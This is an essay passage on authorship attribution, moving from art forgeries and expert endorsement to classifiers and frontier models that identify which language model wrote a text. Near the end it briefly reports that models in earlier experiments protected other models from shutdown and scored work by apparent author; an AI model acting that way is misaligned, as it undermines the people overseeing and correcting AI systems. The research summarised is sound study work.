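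Bredius could have compared the *Emmaus* with a genuine religious Vermeer. He had once owned the *Allegory of Faith*, a plainly Catholic picture in a baroque style, and Dirk Hannema, the director who bought the *Emmaus*, had shown the *Allegory* in his museum. The New York Review of Books finds it amazing that both men had forgotten what Vermeer's religious art looked like. It also notes that the forgeries look exactly like the religious pictures Van Meegeren painted under his own name in the 1920s. His habits were visible in the forgeries, but nobody thought of comparing a supposed Vermeer with the work of a living society portraitist.

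One accepted forgery made the next easier to accept. New Statesman (2021) notes that Van Meegeren sold his later fakes without difficulty, although he admitted that none was nearly as good as the first. The later fakes resembled the *Emmaus*, which now counted as a Vermeer, and museums had put most of the genuine Vermeers into storage during the war. The published list of Vermeer's works was already unreliable. According to Essential Vermeer, six of the fifteen Vermeers in Hannema's 1935 exhibition were not by him. After the scandal, one scholar cut his Vermeer catalogue from 43 paintings to 35.

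Some people recognized the fakes by eye. The dealer Joseph Duveen's firm judged the *Emmaus* a forgery, though other false Vermeers had fooled it a decade earlier. CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting* quotes the private diary of the curator Willy Auping, who thought it absurd that Vermeer could have painted anything as bad as *The Washing of the Feet*, another fake, for which the Dutch state had paid about 1.3 million guilders. Since some people did spot the fakes, the deception seems to have been mainly a failure of the judges, helped by a forger who understood what they were looking for.

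### Why the confession was not enough

In May 1945 investigators traced a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's collection to Van Meegeren, and the police arrested him for collaboration. He said he had painted it himself. He had a strong motive to lie, since selling a national treasure to the enemy could bring the death penalty, and Keisch (1970) recalls in *The Mysterious Box* that many people thought he was lying. He then painted another "Vermeer" under guard, which showed that he could work in the style but not that he had painted the *Emmaus*.

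The court turned to a commission under the Belgian chemist Paul Coremans. Old oil paint is very hard, and according to Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren*, examiners of the time checked for this by dabbing the surface with alcohol and pushing in a hot needle. Van Meegeren had passed the test by mixing his pigments with phenol and formaldehyde and baking the canvas, which turned the mixture into Bakelite. Bakelite is a twentieth-century plastic, so once the chemists knew to look for it, they could show that the paintings were modern.

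Coremans's X-rays also showed remnants of older pictures that Van Meegeren had scraped off. The cracks in the surface did not match those in the layer underneath, as Wei-lun Toh's account of the chemistry explains. The commission found that the picture sold to Göring contained cobalt blue, a pigment that did not exist in Vermeer's time. According to The Art Newspaper's *Van Meegeren's secret supplies* (2010), he used it because he could no longer buy natural ultramarine from his London supplier during the war. He had used natural ultramarine in the *Emmaus*, but later analysis found nineteenth-century pigments in that painting as well.

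The plastic and the pigments proved that Vermeer had not painted the pictures, but investigators needed other evidence to identify Van Meegeren as the forger. He had kept a piece of the canvas he used for the *Emmaus*, and the University of Bristol's *The Hans Van Meegeren Forgeries* reports that the investigators matched it to the painting. In a later lawsuit over a fake *Last Supper*, Coremans produced a photograph of an old hunting scene identical to the one X-rays had revealed beneath the fake. A witness confirmed that Van Meegeren had bought the hunting scene in 1940. Together, this evidence amounted to a provenance and supported Van Meegeren's confession without relying on his honesty.

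A few people still held out, many of them, in Toh's account, buyers or scholars with something to lose. Keisch, Feller and colleagues (1967) then described a test based on radioactivity in white lead, a pigment that painters had used for centuries. Lead ore contains a little uranium, which decays through radium-226 and several other steps into lead-210. Smelting removes most of the radium, so the lead-210 loses its supply and half of it decays every 22 years. After t years,

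excess now = original excess × (1/2)^(t/22),

where the excess is the activity of the lead-210 minus that of the remaining radium.

For the *Emmaus*, the measured activities were 8.5 and 0.8 disintegrations per minute per gram of lead, an excess of 7.7. If the paint were 300 years old, that excess would have halved more than thirteen times from a starting level of nearly 100,000. The highest starting levels in the researchers' samples were between 100 and 200. If the paint were 30 years old, the excess would have started at about 20, which is ordinary. Starting levels vary too much between ores for the test to give an exact date, but no plausible level is consistent with an age of 300 years.

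### Berenson's arrangement with Duveen

Van Meegeren's agent needed Bredius's opinion because by then an expert's certificate was part of what a buyer paid for. American collectors had begun to insist on signed opinions after a case that started in 1908, when the Philadelphia magnate Peter Widener wrote to Hofstede de Groot to ask why his three Vermeers were missing from a new catalogue. Hofstede de Groot came to see the collection and called in Berenson, Bode and others. They concluded that most of the 93 paintings Widener had bought from one dealer were fakes or otherwise worthless.

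That gave dealers a reason to hire the people who signed them. In 1912 Berenson agreed to work for Duveen for a 10 per cent commission, according to the New York Review of Books. Lopez, quoted in the same article, defends the two men on the ground that they made their money from genuine masterpieces. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Berenson helped forgers, but a genuine Renaissance painting can still be attributed to the wrong artist, and a new attribution could change its price enormously. The arrangement was also secret, so buyers could not allow for it.

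A commission makes an expert's endorsement weaker evidence, even if the expert is often right. Suppose an independent expert endorses 90% of the pictures that really are by the named painter and 10% of those that are not. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the painter made the picture by 9. If the hope of a commission raises the second figure to 45%, an endorsement only doubles the odds, even though the expert's eye and the painter's tells may be as good as before.

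It is hard to say how far money swayed Berenson, and in one famous case he gave an opinion that went against his financial interest. In 1937 Duveen wanted to sell a *Nativity* from Lord Allendale's collection as a Giorgione. Berenson insisted that it was an early Titian, and the quarrel ended their partnership. Duveen sold it as a Giorgione anyway, and the National Gallery of Art in Washington, which now owns it, still attributes it to Giorgione. If the museum is right, Berenson made an honest mistake and lost a lucrative connection over it. To measure the bias properly, someone would have to compare the attributions he made for Duveen with those he made when he had nothing to gain, checking both against later evidence that did not come from Berenson.

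### A fingerprint on La Bella Principessa

In 1998 Christie's in New York sold a profile portrait of a young woman, in chalk and ink on vellum, for $21,850. The catalogue described it as German work of the early nineteenth century. The collector Peter Silverman bought it in 2007 for a similar sum, and several scholars then attributed it to Leonardo da Vinci. The most prominent, Martin Kemp of Oxford, named it *La Bella Principessa*. He based his case partly on the shading, which he said was the work of a left-handed artist, as Leonardo was. The Leonardo scholar Pietro Marani replied that imitators had copied this habit before.

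A fingerprint seemed to offer firmer evidence. Peter Paul Biro, a forensic art examiner, studied high-resolution images of the vellum and found a partial print that he called "highly comparable" to one on Leonardo's unfinished *St Jerome*. The ridges on a finger are far more distinctive than a way of drawing ears, but a faint or partial print preserves only some of them, and those may match many other people's fingers. Several fingerprint specialists thought this print had too little detail to support a conclusion. "Highly comparable" also doesn't indicate how often a stranger's print would look just as close. When asked whether he might have been mistaken, Biro answered, "It's possible. Yes." Kemp left the fingerprint out of his later publications.

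Even if the prints had clearly matched, someone would still have had to show that the one on the *St Jerome* was Leonardo's and not an assistant's or a restorer's, and that whoever touched the vellum had also made the drawing. Fingerprints remain an excellent way of identifying people, but this impression was poor, and the examiner claimed more for it than it could support.

The other physical evidence has not settled the matter either. Radiocarbon dating puts the vellum well before the nineteenth century, but forgers can buy old vellum. Kemp and the engineer Pascal Cotte think someone cut the sheet from a book, now in Warsaw, that celebrates the Sforza family of Milan. They matched three holes in the sheet's edge to three of the book's five stitch holes. A secure match would be stronger evidence than any comparison of style. But they concede that nobody can measure the holes in the drawing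 precisely, and there is no trace of the drawing before 1955.

Specialists remain divided. Mina Gregori, who rated Cavalcaselle's record above Morelli's, accepts the attribution to Leonardo, while Carmen Bambach of the Metropolitan Museum, a leading authority on his drawings, does not. The British forger Shaun Greenhalgh claimed in a 2015 memoir that he had made the drawing in the 1970s, with a supermarket cashier as his model. According to one analysis, the white lead in the drawing is at least 225 years old, which counts against his claim unless he used old pigment. He also has no physical evidence comparable to the piece of canvas that supported Van Meegeren's confession.

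## Classifiers that tell models apart by wording and layout

A researcher can generate thousands of texts from each candidate language model and know for certain which model wrote each one, whereas nobody can get new drawings from Leonardo to compare with *La Bella Principessa*. The usual tool for studying these texts is a classifier, a program that learns from examples labelled with their true source and then tries to identify the source of texts it has never seen. With so many examples, it can learn each model's habits of style without anyone listing them first.

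### Five chat systems of 2024

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o (which they call ChatGPT), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, xAI's Grok-2, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They gave all five the same prompts and collected 11,000 answers from each, 10,000 for training the classifier and 1,000 for testing it. Using the same prompts matters because a classifier can otherwise learn differences in topic instead of style, which is also why "war" was a bad word for identifying Madison. If only one model had answered questions about cookery, for example, the classifier could have identified that model by learning to recognise recipes.

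The classifier adds a final layer to an existing language model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers summarising it. The added layer gives each candidate a score. The whole classifier was trained on the first 512 tokens of each answer. With five candidates, it identified the right one for 97.1% of the test answers, against 20% for guessing. With only two, accuracy ranged from 97.2% for telling ChatGPT from DeepSeek to 99.9% for telling Gemini from DeepSeek.

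The result doesn't depend much on the choice of classifier. When Sun and colleagues instead used BERT, a language model from 2018, accuracy was still 91.1%. The result also doesn't seem to depend on the settings for randomly picking each token. When they tried to tell which of two sampling methods had produced a single model's answers, their accuracy never exceeded 59.6%, compared with 50% expected by chance.

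They also tested four open-weight models of similar size, Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. The classifier was right 96.3% of the time for the finished models and 87.3% for their base versions. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Post-training probably strengthens the models' distinguishing habits, though many exist before it. The comparison is rough because the base models were continuing web pages and the finished ones were answering questions.

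### Which features carry the signal

To find out what the classifier was using, Sun and colleagues removed or altered part of the information in the answers and trained a new classifier on the result:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy with five systems |
|---|---|
| Full answers | 97.1% |
| Words only, without punctuation or layout | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Layout marks only, with the text blanked out | 73.1% |
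| The first token only | about 50% |
| The letters in random order | 39.1% |
| A paraphrase by another model | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation by another model | 91.8% |
| A one-paragraph summary by another model | 58.1% |

Most of the signal is in the choice of words. Shuffling the words destroys grammar and argument and leaves only how often each word occurs, yet it lowers the classifier's accuracy by only about six points beyond the drop from removing punctuation and layout. A much simpler classifier, which gave fixed weights to single words and pairs of words, was right 85.5% of the time. This approach resembles Mosteller and Wallace's. Some of the evidence is also similar, since Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than the other four systems. This may be partly because Claude often answered in terse list items, which need few articles.

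The simple classifier's weights also show which phrases were most typical of each system. ChatGPT's included "certainly", "such as" and "overall", and its answers often opened with "Certainly!" or "Below is". Claude's included "based on" and "according to", and it often referred back to the user's material with "According to the text". Among the open-weight models, Llama's typical phrases included "including", while Gemma's included "let me" and "know if", which look like parts of offers of further help. To find broader habits, Sun and colleagues asked a language model to compare unlabelled pairs of answers. It described Grok's answers as comprehensive and rich in language, and Gemini's as concise, with direct openings.

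A classifier using only layout identified the model nearly three times in four. ChatGPT put headings over its answers and bolded the key point of each list item, while Claude used plain lists and wrote many answers with no bold type or headings. Gemini used far more italics than the others. These habits are easy to see and remove, so they are less reliable evidence than habits people tend to overlook.

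Sun and colleagues found that simple instructions did little to hide the habits of the four open-weight models. Asking for a single paragraph of at most 100 words lowered the classifier's accuracy from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking instead for plain text, without lists or bold type, lowered it to 91.4%.

The results for paraphrases and translations are more surprising. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' answers also differ in meaning. Meaning is probably part of the explanation, but a paraphrase also keeps the order of the points, the amount of detail and roughly the length. The new classifier also had an advantage, because it was trained on thousands of paraphrases of the same kind. An investigator whose classifier was trained only on original answers could expect worse results on a paraphrase by an unknown program.

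### Eight families, with the cues removed in steps

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, separated the kinds of evidence more carefully. They took one model from each of eight families (Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and GPT), so guessing which model wrote an answer would be right 12.5% of the time. Each model answered the same 799 prompts, which were in English and mostly open-ended. They trained classifiers on the answers to about four fifths of the prompts and tested on the rest, rotating until they had tested every answer.

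They measured four kinds of feature:

- Layout and length, with 25 counts of such things as words, paragraphs, headings, list items, commas and repeated phrases.
- Style, with 17 measures such as the share of function words and the variety of vocabulary, together with sequences of parts of speech, such as an article followed by an adjective and a noun.
- Wording, meaning the particular words, pairs of words and strings of three to five characters in the answer, with more weight for those that are rare in other answers.
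- An embedding from an OpenAI model, intended to capture meaning.

Their main classifier was a logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight for each candidate, adds up the weighted features and picks the candidate with the highest total. They then removed cues one after another. First they cut words from both ends of each answer, 15 from each end if it was longer than 50 words. Next they deleted the formatting, then the capitals, punctuation, symbols and emojis. Separately, they had GPT-4o mini paraphrase each original answer, then applied the same deletions to the paraphrase.

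| Version of the answer | Layout and length | Style | Wording | Embedding | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 52.4% | 60.7% | 80.1% | 66.0% | 81.4% |
| Ends cut off | 48.8% | 58.9% | 76.3% | 60.8% | 76.1% |
| Formatting also removed | 41.9% | 56.3% | 72.5% | 56.2% | 71.9% |
| Capitals and punctuation also removed | 25.6% | 49.6% | 67.8% | 50.9% | 67.0% |
| Full paraphrase | 48.1% | 53.3% | 68.2% | 57.8% | 71.9% |
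| Full paraphrase, then all the removals | 23.1% | 41.8% | 53.9% | 41.9% | 55.9% |

Wording is the best kind of evidence in every row, and on raw text, adding the other three kinds raises accuracy by little more than a point. Removing the visible marks halves the accuracy of layout. Paraphrasing lowers accuracy by about 12 points for wording but only about 4 for layout, because the paraphraser was instructed to keep the broad organisation of paragraphs and lists. Someone who wants to disguise a text therefore has to change both wording and layout.

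An accuracy of 55.9% is more than four times chance, so Modarres and colleagues are right to stress that much of the signal survives. But a method that is wrong 44% of the time is too weak to support an accusation, though it could help decide where to look next.

A high score from an embedding is weak evidence that two models differ in what they say, because an embedding also records wording and style, as Modarres and colleagues accept. Deleting capitals and punctuation hardly changes what a text means, but it lowered the embedding's accuracy by about five points.

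Modarres and colleagues' 81.4% is well below the 97.1% that Sun and colleagues got for the five systems of 2024, but this may not be because newer models are harder to tell apart. Modarres and colleagues had eight candidates instead of five, about 640 training answers per model instead of 10,000, and a simpler classifier. Sun and colleagues themselves got only 85.5% when they used a logistic regression on words and word pairs, even with all their training data.

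### Length, language and task

Longer texts give more evidence, as with "upon" in the Federalist papers. Modarres and colleagues took answers of at least 400 words in the paraphrased and stripped version and varied how much of each the classifier received. It was right about 22% of the time with 50 words from the beginning or the middle, about 27% with the last 50, and about 50% with the whole answer. The opening is much more useful in raw text, where Sun and colleagues got about 50% from a single token. A stock opening such as "Certainly!" is a strong clue, but a paraphraser or an editor is likely to remove it.

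English may be one of the harder languages for attribution. Modarres and colleagues translated their prompts into Persian and Chinese, collected new answers and trained a new classifier in each language. Accuracy on raw text was 86.4% in Persian and 83.6% in Chinese, both higher than in English. After paraphrase and all the removals, accuracy was about 67% in both languages, against 55.9% in English. Greco, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *MultiGhostBench*, also found stronger cues in Chinese than in English. They suggest that models write Chinese of more uneven quality, which exposes each model's weaknesses, whereas good English from different models looks more alike. If that is right, the advantage may shrink as the models' Chinese improves.

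A classifier trained in one language works poorly in another. Modarres and colleagues had to leave out wording because the vocabularies and scripts differ. Using the remaining features, a classifier trained on English was right 39.0% of the time in Chinese and 34.8% in Persian, and one trained on Persian was right only 19.7% of the time in English. Sun and colleagues reported a high score for Chinese translations, which is consistent with this because they had trained their classifier on translations too.

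The task makes the largest difference of all. Modarres and colleagues wrote a special set of 200 prompts, 40 for each of five tasks, and tested a classifier that had trained only on their other prompts:

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Argument or advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining four source notes | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given passage | 35.9% |

A model that rewrites a passage takes the content, the order and many of the words from the original writer, much as Madison borrowed from Temple in *Federalist* No. 20. Results from open-ended questions are therefore a poor guide to how well attribution would work on a letter or essay that someone wrote and then had a chatbot polish, which people often do.

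The average for rewriting combines very different results for different models. The classifier recognised 75% of the passages rewritten by Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 12.5% of those by GPT-4.1. Claude may have kept more of its own style, but the classifier could also have produced these figures by tending to answer "Claude" when in doubt. Telling these explanations apart would require knowing how many of the other models' passages it attributed to Claude.

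Knowing the prompt would help an investigator identify the model. Modarres and colleagues also averaged the embeddings of all eight models' answers to the same prompt and subtracted that average from each answer's embedding. This removes much of what the prompt contributed and leaves what is peculiar to each model. With the embedding alone, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 48.8% for rewriting, and the average across languages rose from 30.6% to 53.0%. The method needs every candidate model's answer to the same prompt, which an investigator with only an anonymous text does not have.

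### Code

Models show habits of style even in computer code, where strict rules and the need for a correct result should leave less room for them. In *Code Fingerprints*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen to solve 2,869 programming puzzles in C, Go, Java and Python. They collected one set of solutions with comments (notes in ordinary language that the computer ignores) and one without. On puzzles it had not seen, their classifier named the right model for 92.7% of the solutions without comments and 98.4% of those with comments, compared with 25% for guessing.

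Claude gave variables longer, more descriptive names, while ChatGPT more often used short ones. DeepSeek and Qwen often joined the words of a name with underscores, as in "next_number", although the Java convention is to use capitals, as in "nextNumber". ChatGPT's programs were typically the longest and Qwen's the shortest. In one puzzle that Guo and colleagues examined closely, the classifier relied on Claude's explicit chains of conditions and on Qwen's use of a built-in function for adding up a list, but a single puzzle cannot establish how common these habits are.

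Comments in code also show a model's prose habits. ChatGPT wrote the fewest and more often put them at the end of a line of code, whereas Claude and DeepSeek usually gave them a line of their own. Comments were especially useful when the classifier met a new programming language, because a model's English stays much the same when the rules of the code change. After training on C, Go and Java, the classifier identified the model behind 69.7% of the Python programs without comments and 93.5% of those with them.

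Guo and colleagues designed their classifier to identify a program's author regardless of which puzzle the program solves. It estimates the part of each program's embedding that is shared by solutions to the same puzzle and subtracts it, much as Modarres and colleagues subtracted the average answer. For Java without comments, the subtraction raised accuracy only from 92.7% to 93.2%. Most of the classifier's accuracy came from having plenty of comparable training material.

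Solutions to hard puzzles were often easier to attribute than solutions to easy ones. For mathematics and logic, accuracy was 85.4% on easy puzzles and 90.0% on hard ones, probably because an easy puzzle has one standard solution that every model writes. These figures are likely to be too high for files from real projects, which contain a lot of standard code, are edited by several programmers, and are often run through automatic formatters.

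### New subjects and new conditions

A classifier may tell models apart by traces of how researchers collected the texts rather than by the models' own habits. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports this problem in its own data. The dataset contains answers from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without web search, Grok and Perplexity to questions about gifts, companies' reputations and leading brands in various industries. A length limit had cut off 83% of Gemini's answers to the industry questions in mid-sentence, so a classifier could have recognised Gemini by the missing endings.

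Żatuchin therefore cut every answer to its first 800 characters, and the classifier still identified the right service 97.8% of the time. Hiding the brand names made almost no difference. Accuracy was 95.8% with only 24 statistics, mostly on layout and punctuation, compared with the 73.1% that Sun and colleagues got from layout marks alone. Some of that may come from how the answers were collected, since some prompts asked for sources and others did not.

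The hardest test used 360 answers about companies' reputations, none of which were in the classifier's training data. They were collected with a different program, with web search switched on and often with a request for sources. The classifier identified none of Grok's 120 answers correctly and attributed 77 of them to Perplexity. It identified all 120 of Perplexity's answers correctly, but that result is less impressive because it also attributed so many of Grok's answers to Perplexity.

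Żatuchin points out that the version of Grok may also have changed, because nobody recorded which one answered the gift questions. The subject changed too. All of Grok's training answers were about gifts, while Perplexity's were about brands in an industry, which is closer to a company's reputation. The failure has at least three possible causes, and the data are not enough to tell them apart. The result does show that a score of 97.8% under one set of conditions may not hold under another.

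A change of subject alone seems to hurt performance much less. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained several classifiers on news, encyclopaedia articles, academic writing and product reviews from five model families. They tested them on patents and answers to technical questions, with instructions to write in a persona. The score for Sun and colleagues' method fell only from 99.6% to 95.0%. It fell to 65.3% when the test used newer versions of the models as well as new subjects, so an investigator needs to keep the training texts up to date.

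Ko and colleagues developed a more robust method, similar to the likelihood ratios of Mosteller and Wallace. They adapt one language model to each family's texts, so that it predicts how that family writes. For an anonymous text, they compare each token's probability under the different versions. They limit each token's influence, because multiplying all the probability ratios together would let a few odd tokens decide the result, much as "according" carried too much weight under the Poisson model.

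Suppose the only candidates are Claude and GPT. If a token is twice as probable under the Claude version, Claude gets 1 point and GPT gets 1/2. If it is 1,000 times as probable, Claude still gets 1 point and GPT gets 1/1,000. Claude's lead is therefore half a point on the first token and almost 1 point on the second, whereas on the usual logarithmic scale the second token would have counted ten times as much as the first. The method picks the family with the highest average score. In the test with new subjects and new versions, it was right 74.3% of the time, and limiting each token's influence accounted for about five percentage points of that.

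### When the true source is not on the list

Nearly all these figures come from closed sets. A classifier of this kind must choose one of the names it knows, and it can be very confident about a text from a model it has never met. The reason lies in how it turns scores into probabilities. If candidate i has the score s_i, the usual formula is

probability of i = e^(s_i) / (sum of e^(s_j) over all candidates j).

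Suppose a classifier that knows ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi-4 (an open-weight model from Microsoft) receives an answer by Grok. None of them fits well, so all the scores are low:

| Candidate | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | −2 | 0.1353 | 89% |
| DeepSeek | −5 | 0.0067 | 4% |
| Phi-4 | −5 | 0.0067 | 4% |
| Gemini | −6 | 0.0025 | 2% |
| Claude | −7 | 0.0009 | 1% |

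The classifier gives ChatGPT a probability of 89%. The formula uses only the differences between the scores, so the probabilities would be the same if every score were 10 points higher, as might happen with a text that fitted ChatGPT well. A text that fits ChatGPT poorly, but fits the other models much worse, can therefore get the same result as one that fits ChatGPT well.

The scores are invented, but Sun and colleagues ran this experiment. Their classifier, trained on those five models, attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. An investigator who has never heard of Grok might have 500 answers by ChatGPT and 500 by Grok. If the classifier recognises 97% of ChatGPT's answers, it will label 485 of them correctly but also attribute 414 of Grok's to ChatGPT. Only 54% of the answers it attributes to ChatGPT will be ChatGPT's. Wilhelm von Bode was in a similar position when he attributed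 Judith Leyster's *Serenade* to Jan Hals.

A low false-positive rate measured on a closed set of models does not show how often a classifier would misattribute text from a model outside that set. Bitton, Bitton and Nisan (2025), in *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, combined several classifiers to recognise texts by Claude, Gemini, Llama and OpenAI models. When the system named a family, it was right 99.88% of the time, and its false-positive rate was 0.04%. Both rates come from texts by those four families, but the paper also reports some success in telling familiar models from unfamiliar ones.

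To handle text from a model it wasn't trained on, a classifier can answer "none of these" when its confidence is below a threshold. Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wrote the Book?*, tested this on books by ten models, averaging 49,000 words each. They left one model out of the training at a time and checked whether each method would decline to name an author for that model's books. They measured performance by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the right cases and raises few false alarms. A classifier based on short sequences of characters or words scored 0.96 on books by known models and 0.28 on books by an unknown one. The best of the earlier methods scored 0.49 on books by an unknown model.

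Their own method did somewhat better. It runs the book through a small language model and records, at each token, how uncertain the model is about the next one. It then maps how this uncertainty changes from token to token and compares the map with those of books by known authors. One version scored 0.91 on known models and 0.58 on unknown ones. The collection has only 325 books and the scores varied widely between repeated trials, so the exact ranking of the methods is uncertain, but the general drop on unknown models is too large to be due to chance. A whole book also provides far more evidence than an investigator can normally expect.

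The same method rejected every book in a sample by ten human authors. All ten models evidently wrote much more like each other than like humans.

Ko and colleagues also tried a "none of these" option, with GPT, Claude and Gemini as the only candidates. Their system rejects a text if none of the three adapted models predicts it better than the original, unadapted one. It rejected 68% of the texts by one outside model, Falcon3, and 75% of those by another, Granite. But it rejected at most 0.4% of the texts by MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo, which is also outside the three families, and classified 93.8% of them as most like Claude's. An investigator who considered only these three candidates would have attributed nearly all of the MiniMax texts to the wrong developer.

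## Expert readers and frontier models that name the author from one text

A trained classifier needs many labelled texts from every candidate model. The art critics Morelli and Berenson could give an opinion on who painted a single picture because they had already seen so many others. Some people have acquired a similar skill with AI text by using chatbots at work, and the strongest language models are now better at it than these people.

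### Five readers and 300 articles

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles and judge whether a person or an AI had written each one. Half the articles came from American newspapers and magazines. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these from the same title and subtitle. The readers highlighted the passages that influenced them and explained every decision, but nobody told them which answers were right.

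On the first 60 articles, the four readers who did not use AI for writing labelled 57% of the AI texts as AI, but also just over half of the human ones, so they did about as well as guessing. The other five, who often wrote or edited with AI, caught 93% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human ones. Yet the first group rated their confidence at 4.0 out of 5, not far below the second group's 4.4. Their overconfidence fits the researcher Callison-Burch's warning in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that people think they are good at spotting AI when they know the telltale signs.

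The five experts then read four more batches, with AI articles from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrased GPT-4o, and o1-pro, an OpenAI reasoning model, with and without instructions to sound human. By majority vote, the experts misjudged only one of the 300 articles, an o1-pro text they labeled human. Individually they were much less reliable, and one caught only 59% of the AI texts. If five readers each miss one AI text in ten, and their misses are independent, the majority will miss fewer than one in a hundred. Some independence is plausible here because the experts looked for different things. One noticed the names of people in the articles, and another noticed whether quotations sounded natural.

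Vocabulary came up in 53% of the experts' explanations, sentence structure in 36%, grammar and punctuation in 25% and lack of originality in 24%. The experts knew particular words that AI overused, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the less experienced readers took any fancy word as a sign of AI. People make more grammatical mistakes than AI, but the less experienced readers expected them to make fewer.

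The readers were asked to detect AI writing, not to name the model, and some of their best clues would not have identified it. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Such a name is a good sign of AI, but it favours Claude over GPT-4o by only 1.1 to 1. There is weak evidence that readers can also learn the habits of one developer's models. An expert who relied heavily on vocabulary and had never used Claude caught 97% of GPT-4o's articles but 80% of Claude's. However, three others who were new to Claude had no such trouble.

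### One text and no list of candidates

Language models were worse at detection than these readers in early 2025, but not by late 2026. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o a guide to the experts' clues, and it caught 78% of the AI articles but wrongly flagged 11% of the human ones. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon caught 97% of texts written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 English texts by people. This matched Pangram, a leading commercial detector.

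They then prompted a model to attribute a text to an AI by naming the developer, model family and version. Before answering, the model had to list every major feature it found, quote the text exactly, and state which AI model each feature pointed to and how strongly. It then had to weigh the evidence, name the decisive factor and state its confidence. It had no web access, no sample texts and no list of candidates. The set of possible answers was open but fairly small, because the model was told that an AI had written the text and only a few dozen models are plausible answers.

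The texts came from 34 models made by 11 laboratories. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from the same prompts, which gave 2,542 English texts after a few refusals. Half the stories ran to more than 2,000 words and half the news articles to more than 870, so a single text here contains a lot of evidence. Five language models acted as judges:

| Judge | Right laboratory, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right laboratory, all texts | Right model family, all texts | Exact model, all texts |
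|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

In the first column, Opus 5.5 got 97.8% without any examples in the prompt. Sun and colleagues' classifier needed 10,000 training answers from each of five chat systems to reach 97.1%, though it had to name the system and not just the laboratory. Opus 5.5 did about as well in other languages, naming the right laboratory for 98.2% of opinion pieces from the same three companies in Bulgarian, French, Hindi, Japanese, Polish, Russian and Spanish. The classifiers that Modarres and colleagues trained in one language did much worse in another.

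Opus 5.5 traced 98% of these companies' texts to the right company, but an investigator cannot read that figure as the chance that an answer is right. When Opus 5.5 answered "Anthropic", it was right only 41.5% of the time, because it also mistook many texts from the other eight laboratories for Claude's. The 41.5% depends on the mix of texts, and those eight laboratories supplied 62% of the texts in this test. If they had supplied only 5% and Anthropic 30%, with the same error rates, an answer of "Anthropic" would have been right at least 93% of the time.

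### Why the exact model is harder to name

Even when the judges identified the right laboratory, they rarely named the exact model and usually chose an older one from that laboratory. Three of the 34 models came out before mid-2025: Qwen2.5 72B, Gemma 3 27B and Command A. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half of the texts by these three, and Fable 5.2 did so for 64%. For the 24 models released in 2026, Opus 5.5 never named the exact model, and Fable 5.2 did so for only one text in 1,792.

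The likely reason is that a language model learns how other models write from its training data, which doesn't include models released after its cutoff date. A new model may still resemble its predecessors closely enough to reveal which laboratory made it. Opus 5.5 attributed 95% of GPT-6.1 Sol's texts to OpenAI even though Sol came out a week after Opus 5.5, but it could hardly have named Sol as the specific model.

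The cutoff cannot be the whole explanation. Fable 5.2's training data runs to June 2026, and several of the models it failed to name, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had been public for months by then. A model can probably be recognized only after people have had time to post many of its outputs, label them with its name and discuss its habits. Three older models are a small sample, so the 64% is a rough figure.

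The results for human authors support this explanation. Desai and colleagues gave the judges 15,136 anonymous, never-published reviews of papers submitted to a machine-learning conference in 2020. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of them. The researchers had separately asked it to rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It correctly identified the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. It could not have memorised the reviews, so it must have recognised these people from their other writing or from what it had learned about their work.

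### Models identifying their peers

If the difficulty is a lack of labelled examples, putting some in the prompt should help, and a study of political analysis by AI gives some evidence that it does. In some systems, several models assess a political statement in assigned roles, such as critic or defender, and then read one another's work. Earlier experiments had found that models sometimes protect other models from shutdown and score the same work differently depending on its apparent author. Designers can remove the models' names from the prompts, but this helps only if the writing doesn't reveal which model produced it.

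Dietrich (2026), in *Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Large analyse 55 political statements five times each, all under the same instructions. Given each analysis anonymously and a list of the four models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right source 70.4% of the time, against 25% for guessing. With 40 labelled examples in the prompt, its accuracy on analyses of other statements rose to 99.6%. Llama 3.3 70B, an older open-weight model, scored close to chance without examples, though on a small sample, and improved much less with them. A small classifier trained for the task reached an F1 of 0.978 on unseen statements.

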